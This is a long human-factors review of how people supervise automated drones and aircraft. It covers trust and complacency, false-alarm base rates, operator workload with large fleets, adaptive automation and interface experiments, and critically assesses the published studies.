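Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of what is happening and less likely to be able to take over. More automation should therefore help during normal operation but do more harm when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

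The conundrum does not mean that more automation makes flying more dangerous overall. The number of accidents depends on both how often the automation fails and how often the crew fails to recover:

accidents = failures × share that the crew does not recover

If a basic autopilot fails on ten flights in a thousand and the crew recovers nine times, there is one accident. If a better autopilot fails on only two flights in a thousand but the crew, now less skilled, recovers once, there is still one accident, and the fivefold gain in reliability has been cancelled. If the autopilot fails only once per thousand flights and the crew still recovers half the time, the average falls to half an accident. A safety case therefore underestimates accidents if it combines the new autopilot's failure rate with the crew's recovery rate under the old one.

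The prediction about failures would be wrong if people supervising highly automated drones recovered as quickly and as often as people with less automation. A small experiment that Cummings described at the 2018 National Academies workshop supports only part of the prediction. Supervisory control of an army drone helped people in normal conditions. In a simulated accident it could slow them down, but the results were no worse than with manual control.

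### Trust and reliance

An operator also has to decide whether to leave a task to the machine at all. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, distinguish trusting a machine from actually relying on it. An operator might trust a drone's automatic landing but still land by hand because switching it on takes too long. Trust rests on three kinds of information:

- Performance is what the machine does, such as how often it has landed on target.
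- Process is how it works. A drone that finds its landing pad by camera, for example, may struggle in the dark.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, perhaps for flat ground and not for the deck of a moving boat.

New users may know what a machine is for before they have seen it perform, so they can start with considerable faith in it and learn how reliable it is later. Trust between people tends to develop in the opposite order, starting with each other's track record.

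Good trust calibration requires more than the right average level of trust. Trust should also change noticeably when the machine's reliability changes, a property Lee and See call resolution. And it should be specific to a function and a situation, so that an operator can trust the autopilot but not the image software, or trust the image software at noon but not at dusk.

Overtrust can lead to misuse, in which people rely on automation where they should not. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

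Trust changes with experience, but with a delay. Lee and Neville Moray analysed how operators of a simulated plant responded to faults in the early 1990s, and found that a simple exponential curve described the changes well. After a temporary fault,

remaining loss of trust = initial loss × e^(−t/τ)

where t is the time since the fault and τ sets the speed of recovery. If τ were 10 minutes, 37 per cent of the loss would remain after 10 minutes and 5 per cent after 30. In 1994, their equation accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in operators' reliance.

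But trust did not always recover fully, even when the automation improved. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automation worked. An operator who ignores a detector's marks still sees them on the video and can find out that they were right, but one who always lands by hand doesn't learn how well automatic landing works.

This feedback should magnify small differences in trust. If two operators can choose when to use automatic landing, and one starts out trusting it slightly more, their reliance on it should drift apart, because the more trusting operator keeps seeing successful landings while the other sees none. If their reliance converged despite this difference in experience, this part of the theory would be wrong.

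### Complacency and automation bias

An operator who trusts a machine too much may stop checking it after it has worked well for a long time, a lapse of attention called complacency. The operator may also give the machine's answer too much weight relative to other evidence, an error of judgement called automation bias.

Suppose search software has marked nobody in a field. A complacent operator, busy on the radio, never looks at the video, while a biased operator sees a patch of red cloth in it but dismisses it because the software did not mark it. Bias can also lead an operator to act when they should not, for example by sending a rescue team to a log that the software has labelled as a person, even though the bark is visible in the picture.

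Checking less is often reasonable when the automation is reliable and the operator has other work. It becomes complacency when the operator checks less than the risk warrants. A trusting personality is a poor predictor of complacency. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh and colleagues in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, against 18.7 per cent for the others. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

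An alarm or a lighter workload might help a complacent operator but would do little for a biased one, who might do better by judging the raw video before seeing the software's answer. Eye tracking could test whether complacency and automation bias are distinct. If complacency is at work, operators should look at the raw video less often as the software proves reliable and other tasks pile up. If automation bias is a separate mechanism, some operators should accept a wrong answer even after examining the evidence against it. If only operators who had not looked made mistakes, automation bias would not be needed as a separate explanation.

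### Rare targets and false alarms

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms if its target is rare. Suppose drones take 10,000 photographs of a moor, and 20 of them show a person. The software flags 95 per cent of the photographs that show someone and 2 per cent of those that do not.

| | Person in photograph | Nobody in photograph | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 200 | 219 |
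| Not flagged | 1 | 9,780 | 9,781 |

Only 19 of the 219 alerts, or just under 9 per cent, are real. In general,

share of alerts that are real = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where s is the share of real cases that the software flags, f is the share of empty photographs that it flags, and p is the share of photographs that show a person. When p is very small, even a low f produces more false alerts than real ones.

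The operator should therefore check every alert, even though most are false, but can skip the unflagged photographs, which are almost certainly empty. Checking every alert is hard to keep up, and after dozens of false alarms people may start dismissing alerts at a glance. If they dismiss half the real ones, the search keeps only 9 or 10 of the 19 photographs that the software correctly flagged. The software is still worth using, because checking 219 alerts for ten seconds each takes about 37 minutes, while looking at all 10,000 photographs for a minute each, the minimum Murphy found after the Texas floods, would take 167 hours.

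Overall accuracy is misleading here. The software classifies 98 per cent of the photographs correctly, but software that never flagged anything would classify 99.8 per cent correctly. Under Dzindolet's rule, the operator overrides the machine only when the operator is more likely to be right. The operator therefore has to apply the rule separately to the photographs the software flags and to those it doesn't.

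Training can make the problem worse. If instructors place people in 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs so that trainees have something to find, the system produces 1,900 real alerts and 160 false ones, so 92 per cent of alerts are real. Trainees who learn to trust alerts at that rate will trust them far too much on the moor, and after a run of false alarms they may trust them too little. A stricter setting that flagged 80 per cent of the real cases and 0.2 per cent of the empty photographs would produce 16 real alerts and 20 false ones on the moor, but it would miss four photographs of people instead of one.

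If people respond separately to alerts and to the absence of alerts, false alarms should mainly make them slower to act on alerts, while missed targets should mainly make them check more when there is no alert. Experiments in which both kinds of error impaired both responses equally would be evidence against this theory.

### Teammate or tool

Calling a machine a teammate affects trust because the word suggests what the machine can do and who will notice its mistakes. Some researchers support the FAA's advice against the word. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots could not be teammates because they lacked robust mental models and had little self-awareness. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) lists their requirements for teammates, including sharing a goal, putting the group's needs first and trusting one another.

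Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the idea of machines as "teammates" or "co-active partners" and argues that designers can combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically but previews the picture and leaves the person to press the button. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists Shneiderman's alternatives to the teammate: supertools, remotely operated "tele-bots", appliances with narrow tasks, and control centres. In all four, it is clear who is responsible. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarises the critics' concern that shared agency with a machine teammate makes this unclear.

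*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) accepted that AI at the time fell well short of an effective teammate, but defended teaming as a design goal. It described a team as members with different roles who depend on each other. Members need not have equal authority or ability; search dogs, for example, work in teams with people, who stay in charge. McCarthy reports a related complaint that advocates of treating machines as tools fail to distinguish a machine that works with people from one that is as capable as a person. Critics of the tool view also find its examples, such as cameras and GPS devices, too simple for the work in question.

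Co-active design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, is a method for building human-machine teams. Designers first work out where the person and the machine depend on each other, then make sure each can observe, predict and direct the other as the work requires.

The two sides would build different systems for the river search. Suppose one drone in a group loses its thermal camera. In a tool-like control centre, the operator would have previewed every route before launch, and the map would now show which stretch of river nobody had searched. The operator would send another drone, could reverse that order, and would see confirmation when the drone had completed it. Interlocks would prevent unsafe orders, such as launching with too little battery, and a log would record who ordered what.

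A team-like system would also need a model of its operator. It would work out which other drone could cover the gap, detect that the operator was busy on the radio, and hold its proposal until it was useful or urgent. The operator could accept the proposal, change it or ask for the reason behind it. Such anticipation is difficult. National Academies describes a study of a three-member drone crew in which a synthetic teammate could communicate in restricted language but did not anticipate what the others needed to know. The human members had to ask, which delayed their work, and coordination eventually broke down across the crew.

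Even when anticipation works, software that changes its behaviour according to how busy the operator seems is harder to predict, and both sides want predictability. But the tool-like design leaves all the coordination to one person, who may be supervising many drones. Neither approach avoids Bainbridge's ironies. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* lists fading skills and vigilance among its unsolved problems, and the National Academies committee made timely human control a condition for a successful team.

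If the case for teammates is right, crews should do better with software that anticipates their needs than with otherwise identical software that only answers requests, especially when plans change during a mission. If they don't, there is little reason to model the operator. The objection to the word "teammate" could be tested by giving two groups the same drones and controls and calling the software a teammate in only one of them. If the objection is right, that group should check the software less, or be less sure who was responsible for a missed victim. McCarthy expects people to treat such machines as teammates whatever designers call them. If so, the label would make little difference.

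## Experiments on workload and the number of machines

In 2007, Mary Cummings and colleagues published two estimates of how many vehicles one operator could handle, four or five in one case and up to 12 in the other. Porat and colleagues explain such figures by dividing the work into three layers. The innermost is keeping the aircraft stable, the middle is navigation, and the outermost is managing the mission and payload. Both estimates assume that software does the two inner layers. An operator with four or five vehicles still managed the mission and payload of each.

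The higher estimate came from an experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that flew themselves, and reassigned them in flight to new targets. Performance and situation awareness dropped significantly at 16. The operators did not have to search video or bring the missiles back, so 12 is a poor guide to how many search drones one person could supervise.

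Porat and colleagues found a similar gap in simulations published in 2016. An experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control only three. Supervising meant checking that each drone was working properly. In the first version of the task, five military operators compared 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist, which took about five minutes for each drone. At that pace, checking five drones takes 25 minutes, and a fault that appears just after a check could go unnoticed for nearly that long. Coloured fault warnings and moderate automation made 15 drones manageable, so the limit came as much from the checklist as from the operators.

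### NASA's simulations of one pilot with several aircraft

In a 2019 experiment, Monk and colleagues showed how pilots leave a second traffic alert waiting while they deal with the first. They also measured the effect on the pilots' other work. In each 40-minute run, the pilots sent large drones to circle a series of targets, spending four or five minutes at each, while avoiding other traffic.

| | One aircraft | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
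|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which separation was lost | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Average delay before returning to the route | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Average time wasted circling a finished target | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Average missions completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Adding aircraft hurt efficiency much more than safety. With three aircraft, pilots completed about 3.1 missions per aircraft. The two extra aircraft in the last column added only 1.7 missions each, because they spent much of their time circling targets they had already finished with.

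Performance slipped on the tasks that had no alarm. A traffic conflict set off a sound, but pilots had to time each target by watching an on-screen stopwatch, and no sound signaled when it was safe to return to the route. A chime might have recovered some of the lost time. The pilots wanted to program routes and circling times in advance, and said they could comfortably manage at most about three aircraft.

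A more recent NASA project produced a similar number, but from weaker evidence. In January 2026, the magazine Aerospace America reported on simulations at NASA's Langley Research Center in which operators gave feedback while supervising several aircraft. The operators expected to need more automation for routine work so that they could concentrate on one problem at a time. They worried about the amount of information when researchers showed them still pictures of a display with ten aircraft, and the researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task. One consultant took this as the first practical indication that the limit is four. But opinions about a still picture can't show at what point between four and ten aircraft performance would decline, and Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

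### Six pilots and 76 delivery drones

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six working pilots from Wing, a drone-delivery company, using Wing's control screen and simulator. Each pilot worked two one-hour sessions, the first with about 29 drones in the air and the second with an average of 76. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and arm muscle activity, and an algorithm turned the recordings into a workload estimate from 0 to 100. Scores below 20 counted as underload, and scores of 60 or more as overload.

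The average estimate was about 29 in both sessions. The researchers had also built a mathematical model of the job, in which the workload of watching n drones is

w = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

where a is the workload of watching one. The logarithm reflects the idea that people scan a crowded display more efficiently than one item at a time. Going from 29 drones to 76 raises w by 18 per cent, whereas a model that added the same amount for every drone would raise it by 162 per cent. With traffic and bad weather included, the model predicted average scores of 78 for the smaller fleet and 92 for the larger one. Even with the gentler curve, it predicted heavy overload for pilots who turned out to be nowhere near it.

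The likely reason is that the pilots' work barely grew with the fleet. Wing's drones took orders, flew and landed by themselves. The pilots' main decision was whether to pause new departures, and they focused mostly on a display of crewed aircraft, whose number does not rise when Wing launches more drones.

Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. Every pilot worked with the larger fleet second, when the task was familiar, so practice could have hidden a real increase in workload. A sample of six is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The study does establish that a pilot can watch a very large fleet without overload if the drones need almost nothing from the pilot.

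The pilots answered more than 92 per cent of the situation awareness questions correctly, but most of their mistakes came from one event. Near the end of the first session, a line of coded weather text showed the wind rising from 12 knots to 22, and the pilots should have paused operations. More than two minutes later, four of the six had not responded correctly. Three still had not after more than five minutes, although the experimenters had told them roughly when to expect a weather update. Nearly all of them dealt with bad weather correctly in the second session, which the researchers attributed to learning.

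In another of Adams's simulations, pilots had more trouble with a much smaller fleet. According to Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, they successfully supervised four aircraft in complex situations but performed worse when they had to avoid other traffic, especially when two aircraft entered the area at once from distant places. Adams told the m:N Working Group, a NASA-sponsored group that studies crews with several aircraft, that communication demands, not the number of drones, had driven changes in workload and performance (*Meeting Summary*, 2025). Aptima (2026), the company that runs the group's meetings, says the density of other air traffic and the size of the area also matter.

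### One supervisor, three air taxis and live controllers

Communication was central to a simulation that Wisk and NASA completed in 2026. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-passenger air taxi with no cockpit, which a supervisor on the ground will oversee. In the simulation, each supervisor oversaw three of these aircraft on fixed routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 65 kilometres apart. Air traffic controllers at NASA's Ames Research Center spoke to the supervisors and handled the flights alongside conventional traffic, using their existing tools and procedures. Talking to controllers made this a harder test than watching a delivery fleet, because a supervisor can't hold two radio conversations at once.

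The trial lasted four days. Brinkmann reports in *Aerospace America* that some scenarios involved an abandoned landing and a diversion to another site, and that supervisors sometimes faced more than one emergency at once. The researchers measured how quickly supervisors answered controllers, how long tasks took, situation awareness, and workload. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index and the Bedford scale, a ten-point scale on which operators rate their spare capacity.

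Wisk (2026) described the trial in its July announcement as proof that the arrangement is feasible, but gave no results for any of these measures. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026), published about two weeks later, gave none either. Wisk also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it simulated at a time or per day. Without figures, readers cannot tell whether the supervisors handled three aircraft easily or were close to their limit. It would be most useful to compare response times when one aircraft was in trouble and when two were, since in the NASA experiment of 2019 the second aircraft waited about twice as long for a response.

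### When the number of drones changes

The studies so far kept fleet size roughly constant within each run. Real fleets shrink when drones fail or land to recharge, and grow when they return. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) ran two online studies, with 16 and 18 people, to test how such changes affect a person watching a swarm.

Participants watched seven-second clips in which coloured dots, representing drones, flocked across a map. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. At the end of the clip, participants chose its colour from four options and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. The first study used swarms of 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by two, or not at all, from one clip to the next. The second used 8 to 24 drones and changes of up to 16. The researchers compared each result with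 results from clips that had the same number of drones and followed a clip with that number too.

Small changes in swarm size hardly affected accuracy but did affect workload ratings. When a swarm had just grown by two drones, people rated their workload the same as or lower than they did for a swarm that had stayed at that size. When the swarm had just shrunk by two, they rated their workload the same or higher. Hunt and colleagues call the first effect "easing in" and the second "workload residue", meaning that effort from the harder clip carries over into the easier one. The same pattern appeared with changes of four drones, though less clearly for decreases.

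With changes of eight or more, the difference in ratings disappeared. Accuracy now fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. The researchers suggest that a large jump shocks people into a mental reset, and some participants described sudden increases as stressful. On a five-point scale, average surprise was about 2.3 for increases and 1.9 for decreases.

The evidence for a reset is weak. Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, and they count the prediction as supported, but the differences in workload shrank as the jumps grew. They report no significance tests, so it is unclear how much of the pattern in the two small samples is due to chance.

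A simpler explanation is that people repeat their previous rating. Someone who has just rated a swarm of 12 drones as a 4 may well give a swarm of 10 another 4, because the two are hard to tell apart. That rating will look too high after a decrease and too low after an increase. After a jump from 8 drones to 20, the difference is obvious, so the person reconsiders. This would produce all three patterns in the ratings without any leftover mental effort. Measuring pupil size or heart rate during the clips would help to separate the two explanations.

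The task is also very different from a supervisor's job. A participant in the first study watched about 100 clips, less than 12 minutes of flight in total, and never gave a drone an instruction. Software can easily detect that a drone has vanished. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge this and use the task only to measure how well people keep track of many moving things. They still advise designers to add drones in small steps and remove them in large ones. This advice would be easy to test in a realistic simulator, but there is not yet a good reason to build it into a working system.

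### Boredom and vigilance

Adding drones does not necessarily keep a supervisor busy. Wing's pilots rated their workload lower with 76 drones than with 29. Their average score with 76 was 18 out of 100, which the researchers classed as underload. The lowest possible score was 14, because each of the seven ratings behind it started at 1, so an average of 18 means that pilots gave most parts of the job the lowest rating or close to it.

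Cummings and colleagues studied this kind of work over a longer period in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Thirty people each supervised a group of simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time and found it harder to stay focused as the hours passed.

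Distraction did not always lead to poor results. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the second best scored only one per cent lower while distracted for almost a third of it. That person looked away and back at regular intervals, often enough to respond when the software needed help. The strategy suits a job in which requests can wait a few minutes. It would fail if the operator had to answer a drone within 30 seconds, and a four-hour session with a request every half hour includes only about eight requests that a distracted operator could miss.

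Later work found that accuracy can decline even when operators have something to do. In *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019), Ryan Wohleber, Gerald Matthews and colleagues had more than 100 people do surveillance tasks with several simulated drones for two hours, at a deliberately low workload. Accuracy on the harder task fell over time, especially for people with less reliable automation. Operators also relied on the automation less on that task as time went on, so boredom doesn't always lead to complacency. A supervisor near the end of a shift may ignore good advice from the machine as well as accept bad advice.

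The missed wind change in the Wing study only partly fits this research. Experienced pilots missed it within an hour, even though they knew observers were recording them, but unfamiliarity with the test may explain this better than boredom. Either way, an alarm would have been more dependable than asking the pilots to concentrate harder.

### Adaptive automation

A supervisor can have too much work at one moment and too little at another. In adaptive automation, software adjusts its share of the work during the mission according to a measure of how the operator is coping. Researchers have tried several triggers for these adjustments.

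A drop in a person's performance can be used to trigger automation. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), Raja Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser gave people a simulated reconnaissance mission with air and ground vehicles. The participants identified targets, planned routes, answered messages and watched a map for changes. They worked without automation, with software that always helped to identify targets, and with an adaptive version that switched on the same help only if they were missing too many changes on the map. Both kinds of help improved the detection of changes and reduced workload compared with manual control, and the adaptive kind did significantly better on both measures.

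Other designs use physiological signals as the trigger. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell trained software in 2007 to recognise high workload from physiological recordings of people in a drone simulation. Porat and colleagues report that tailoring the automation and the difficulty to each person had more potential benefit than using group averages. Such tailoring means that every new operator needs a calibration session, and perhaps another when they are tired or ill.

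In the Wing study's session with 76 drones, the average workload estimate hardly changed when a single crewed aircraft came near. It was 30.4 in the ten minutes of the encounter, compared with 30.7 in the routine ten minutes before and 28.6 in the routine ten minutes after. Individual estimates typically varied by about six points, so a system sensitive enough to react to the encounter would also react to much ordinary variation. The choice of measure also matters, because a system that handed work back to the pilot whenever workload fell below 20 would have done so often if it used the pilots' own ratings, but rarely if it used the sensors.

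Repeatedly switching a task between the operator and the software is a danger in itself. If software takes over marking possible sightings when an operator's workload score rises above 60 and returns the task when it falls below 60, the task can keep switching, because the help lowers the workload and returning the task raises it again. Engineers can prevent this by setting the two thresholds apart, for example starting the help at 60 and ending it at 40. But an operator absorbed in a radio call may still not notice that the task has come back, leaving nobody marking sightings. As in other takeovers, the operator also has to work out what the machine has been doing each time the task returns.

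Frequent changes of plan can have a similar drawback. Porat and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which Cummings and colleagues varied how often software proposed new plans for a group of vehicles. Rapid replanning could cause high workload and eventually worsen the whole system's results, because the operator has to deal with each new plan.

Letting the operator decide avoids most of the surprise. In 2013, Gloria Calhoun and colleagues gave pilots four modes, from manual control to high-level "plays" that the software carried out, and let them switch during the mission. The results were promising, and participants asked for even more freedom to mix modes within one task. But choosing a mode takes attention, and an overloaded operator has little to spare. A reasonable compromise is for the software to offer help that the operator can accept, and to act on its own only in emergencies. About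 70 per cent of the pilots in NASA's 2019 study said they would be comfortable with software automatically avoiding threats that needed immediate action.

The level of workload that the software should aim for is also uncertain. Hunt and colleagues cite 2020 research in which people controlling drones did better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant. A system that smoothed out every peak might remove variation that helps operators stay alert.

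### Short tasks, volunteers and staged faults

NASA's pilots met six traffic conflicts in 40 minutes. Because conflicts were so frequent, 15 pilots were enough to compare response times with one, three and five aircraft, but those times are also closer to a best case than to what an employer should expect on a quiet shift.

Measuring rare failures takes far more data than these experiments collect. The NASA pilots lost separation in none of 86 conflicts when controlling one aircraft and in 2 of 89 when controlling five. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 86 conflicts that is 3.5 per cent, which is higher than the 2.2 per cent observed with five aircraft. The experiment therefore can't show whether controlling five aircraft is more dangerous than controlling one. Demonstrating a rate below one in a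 thousand would take about 3,000 conflicts without a loss of separation, or about 500 of NASA's 40-minute runs.

The choice of participants also limits the findings. Online volunteers are suitable for basic questions about attention, such as how many moving dots a person can follow. But they have no training and face no consequences if a drone is lost, so their performance is weak evidence of how a trained crew would perform. Professional pilots are more representative but scarce, and the six in the Wing study already knew the company's system well. A new recruit, or a pilot used to another company's drones, might have found it much harder to handle 76 drones.

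An experiment with staged faults can measure how long a pilot takes to notice high winds or an approaching aircraft, but not how the pilot would handle a fault the experimenters did not anticipate. Aptima describes a plan by part of the NASA-sponsored group to simulate operations thousands of times, with people intervening at different rates, to find out when a crew no longer has a safety margin. The results will depend on how often real drones need a person to intervene, which has to be measured in actual flights.

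## Experiments on awareness, trust and interface design

### Degrees of automation

The lumberjack effect is the prediction that more automation helps people until it fails, then leaves them worse off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested this prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they describe in their 2020 reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it automates later stages of the work, such as deciding as well as analysing, or takes over more of one stage.

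Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if a measure always rose with more automation, −1 if it always fell, and 0 if there was no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
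|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the direction the theory predicts, but the individual experiments had conflicting results. With more automation, workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Tau also measures only how consistent an effect is, so a designer can't tell from an average of −0.34 whether takeovers became slightly slower or much slower.

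The trade-off was sharpest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, because people keep better track of a situation when they choose the actions themselves. A search drone crosses this boundary when it picks its own next search area instead of marking warm spots and waiting for its operator to decide where to go. Six experiments compared systems on both sides of the boundary, but only two measured performance after a takeover. The average tau in those two was −0.90, which seems a strong argument for leaving the choice to the operator.

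In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of those four involved drones. In one, military personnel who were new to the task planned drone routes, and they did worse with more automation even while it worked. The other found no consistent effect on performance or awareness. Airline pilots in a full simulator performed better with more automation, but an experiment with air traffic controllers, the only one of the four to measure takeovers, found no effect on any measure.

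In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported on licensed crews who followed realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of automation. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and the predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, while the software that guided the crews kept working. The awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important but not what the readings were. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, and its eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators had also reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms in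 *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

Their disagreement about what counts as a failure matters for drones. If a motor loses power while the flight software works, more automation may well help, because the software can diagnose the motor and head for a safe landing site. If the software has the wrong position, an operator who has relied on it has also lost their main source of information. In other accidents, the automation does exactly what its designers intended, as when a drone returns home in a straight line at its preset height and hits a hill. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), a commentary on airliner accidents, argues that displays need to make the automation's behaviour clear in these cases too.

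The trade-off is therefore well supported for students doing simple tasks but unsettled for trained crews. Laboratory results may understate it, because most experiments stage several failures in one session, and people tend to get better at catching them after the first.

### A vibrating vest

A display that uses touch might keep operators informed when their eyes are busy. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University. Each person watched a simulated ground vehicle or drone that travelled by itself for about ten seconds. A sound then signalled danger, and up to three other vehicles closed in from about 50 metres away. Participants had no time limit and pressed a key when they felt confident, then reported how many hazards there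 were, where they were and in what order they came.

The information came from four camera views on large monitors, from a vest with 40 small vibrating motors while the monitors were off, or from both. For both vehicles, a vibration on the back showed the direction of a hazard. For the drone, a vibration on the upper chest or abdomen also showed whether the hazard was above or below. Each participant did three trials with each of the six combinations, and after each trial rated their awareness with SART and their workload with the NASA Task Load Index.

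| | Cameras | Vest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated awareness, ground vehicle | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Rated awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, ground vehicle | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

(The article's text gives 23.69 for the highest awareness score, but its component ratings add up to the 25.45 in its table.)

People reported lower awareness and higher workload when they watched the drone. The vest raised awareness ratings, with or without the cameras, and did not significantly change workload. With only 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small increase in workload.

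Oddly, people felt more aware with the monitors off. For the drone, the vest alone scored 5.5 points higher than the cameras alone. About 3.3 of those points came from lower ratings of demand (which SART subtracts), 2.0 from better understanding and 0.3 from available attention. Someone who cannot see 14 drones at three different heights has less reason to call the situation complex, so part of the higher awareness score may come from knowing less about the surroundings. The difference in demand was not statistically significant by itself, and understanding improved significantly only when people had both the vest and the cameras.

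The ratings may also reflect confidence. The vest always indicated the right position, which was one of the things participants had to report, so they naturally felt sure of their answers. Wang and colleagues cite a 1998 comparison in which SART scores varied with operators' confidence and their opinion of their own performance, while SAGAT scores varied with what they knew. The participants' hazard reports could have shown whether the vest helped them locate more hazards, which would justify the higher ratings, or only made them overconfident, but the published results do not include the reports' accuracy. A working vest would also depend on sensors that sometimes miss hazards, and an operator who had learned to trust it might assume that no signal meant no hazard.

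The comparison between platforms has a different problem, because the two tasks differed in several ways. Hazards could come from eight positions around the ground vehicle, all on one level, but from 14 around the drone, at three heights. Three hazards could appear in 56 combinations of positions around the ground vehicle and 364 around the drone. The drone's vest code had two parts instead of one, and its cameras pointed up and down, while the ground vehicle's pointed to the front left and front right. The experiment shows that this drone task was harder than this ground task. Repeating it with eight drones at a single height would help show whether flight itself makes monitoring harder.

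### FleetScape

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested what operators knew as well as how aware they felt. FleetScape is a mixed-reality table for supervising a fleet of drones. Through a headset, the operator sees a three-dimensional miniature of some city blocks within the real room. It shows the drones, their planned inspection points, the boundaries around each building and the surfaces they have already scanned. A flat map and a list of alerts float beside it. The operator can zoom in on one drone and steer it by hand, redraw its route or return it to autopilot while the other drones continue autonomously.

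In an early version of the zoom, the view turned towards a selected drone and followed it. This made it quicker to take control, but pilots said they lost their sense of the wider mission, so the final version only centres the drone and zooms in gently.

Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, used the table to inspect five simulated buildings in seven-minute runs with 5, 10 and 15 drones. Drones sometimes lost their satellite positioning and stopped until the pilot helped, which happened more often in larger fleets. The pilots took a SAGAT test three times in each run, with questions such as which buildings had drones working on them and why any drones had stopped. When the answer was a list, the score was the number of correct items divided by the number of different items in the pilot's answer and the true answer combined, so wrong guesses lowered it as well as omissions. For example,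 if drones were working on buildings A, B and C and the pilot said B, C and D, the score was two out of four, or 0.5.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested awareness of the drones (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Tested awareness of the mission (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated awareness | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Workload on the Bedford scale (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
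| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots lost track of individual drones between 5 and 10 drones. Between 10 and 15, their scores on the awareness test barely changed but they rated their own awareness lower, so here too the ratings and the test measured different things. Xu and colleagues conclude that a pilot can supervise 5 to 10 drones this way. They treat the fan-out of 10.6 they had calculated from earlier trials as an upper limit.

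The lower output per drone in the largest fleet is poor evidence for that conclusion, because the pilots were running out of buildings to inspect. The buildings had 532 inspection points, so 15 drones could cover at most 35.5 each on average, fewer than each drone covered in the 10-drone fleet. One of the awareness scores may overstate the pilots' awareness with larger fleets. Pilots got better at naming the buildings with active drones as the fleet grew, which the researchers credit to the display of scanned surfaces. But with 15 drones and only five buildings, pilots could often have been right by guessing all five.

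The pilots' descriptions of their work are more informative. One pilot redirected drones to finish the smaller buildings first when flying five, but with a large fleet concentrated on keeping the drones safe and had little attention left for improving the plan. Another managed 15 drones by placing route points before take-off. One licensed pilot said they would be comfortable with five drones in real work but would fly 15 only in a simulator. Two asked for a way to group drones by building and command each group together.

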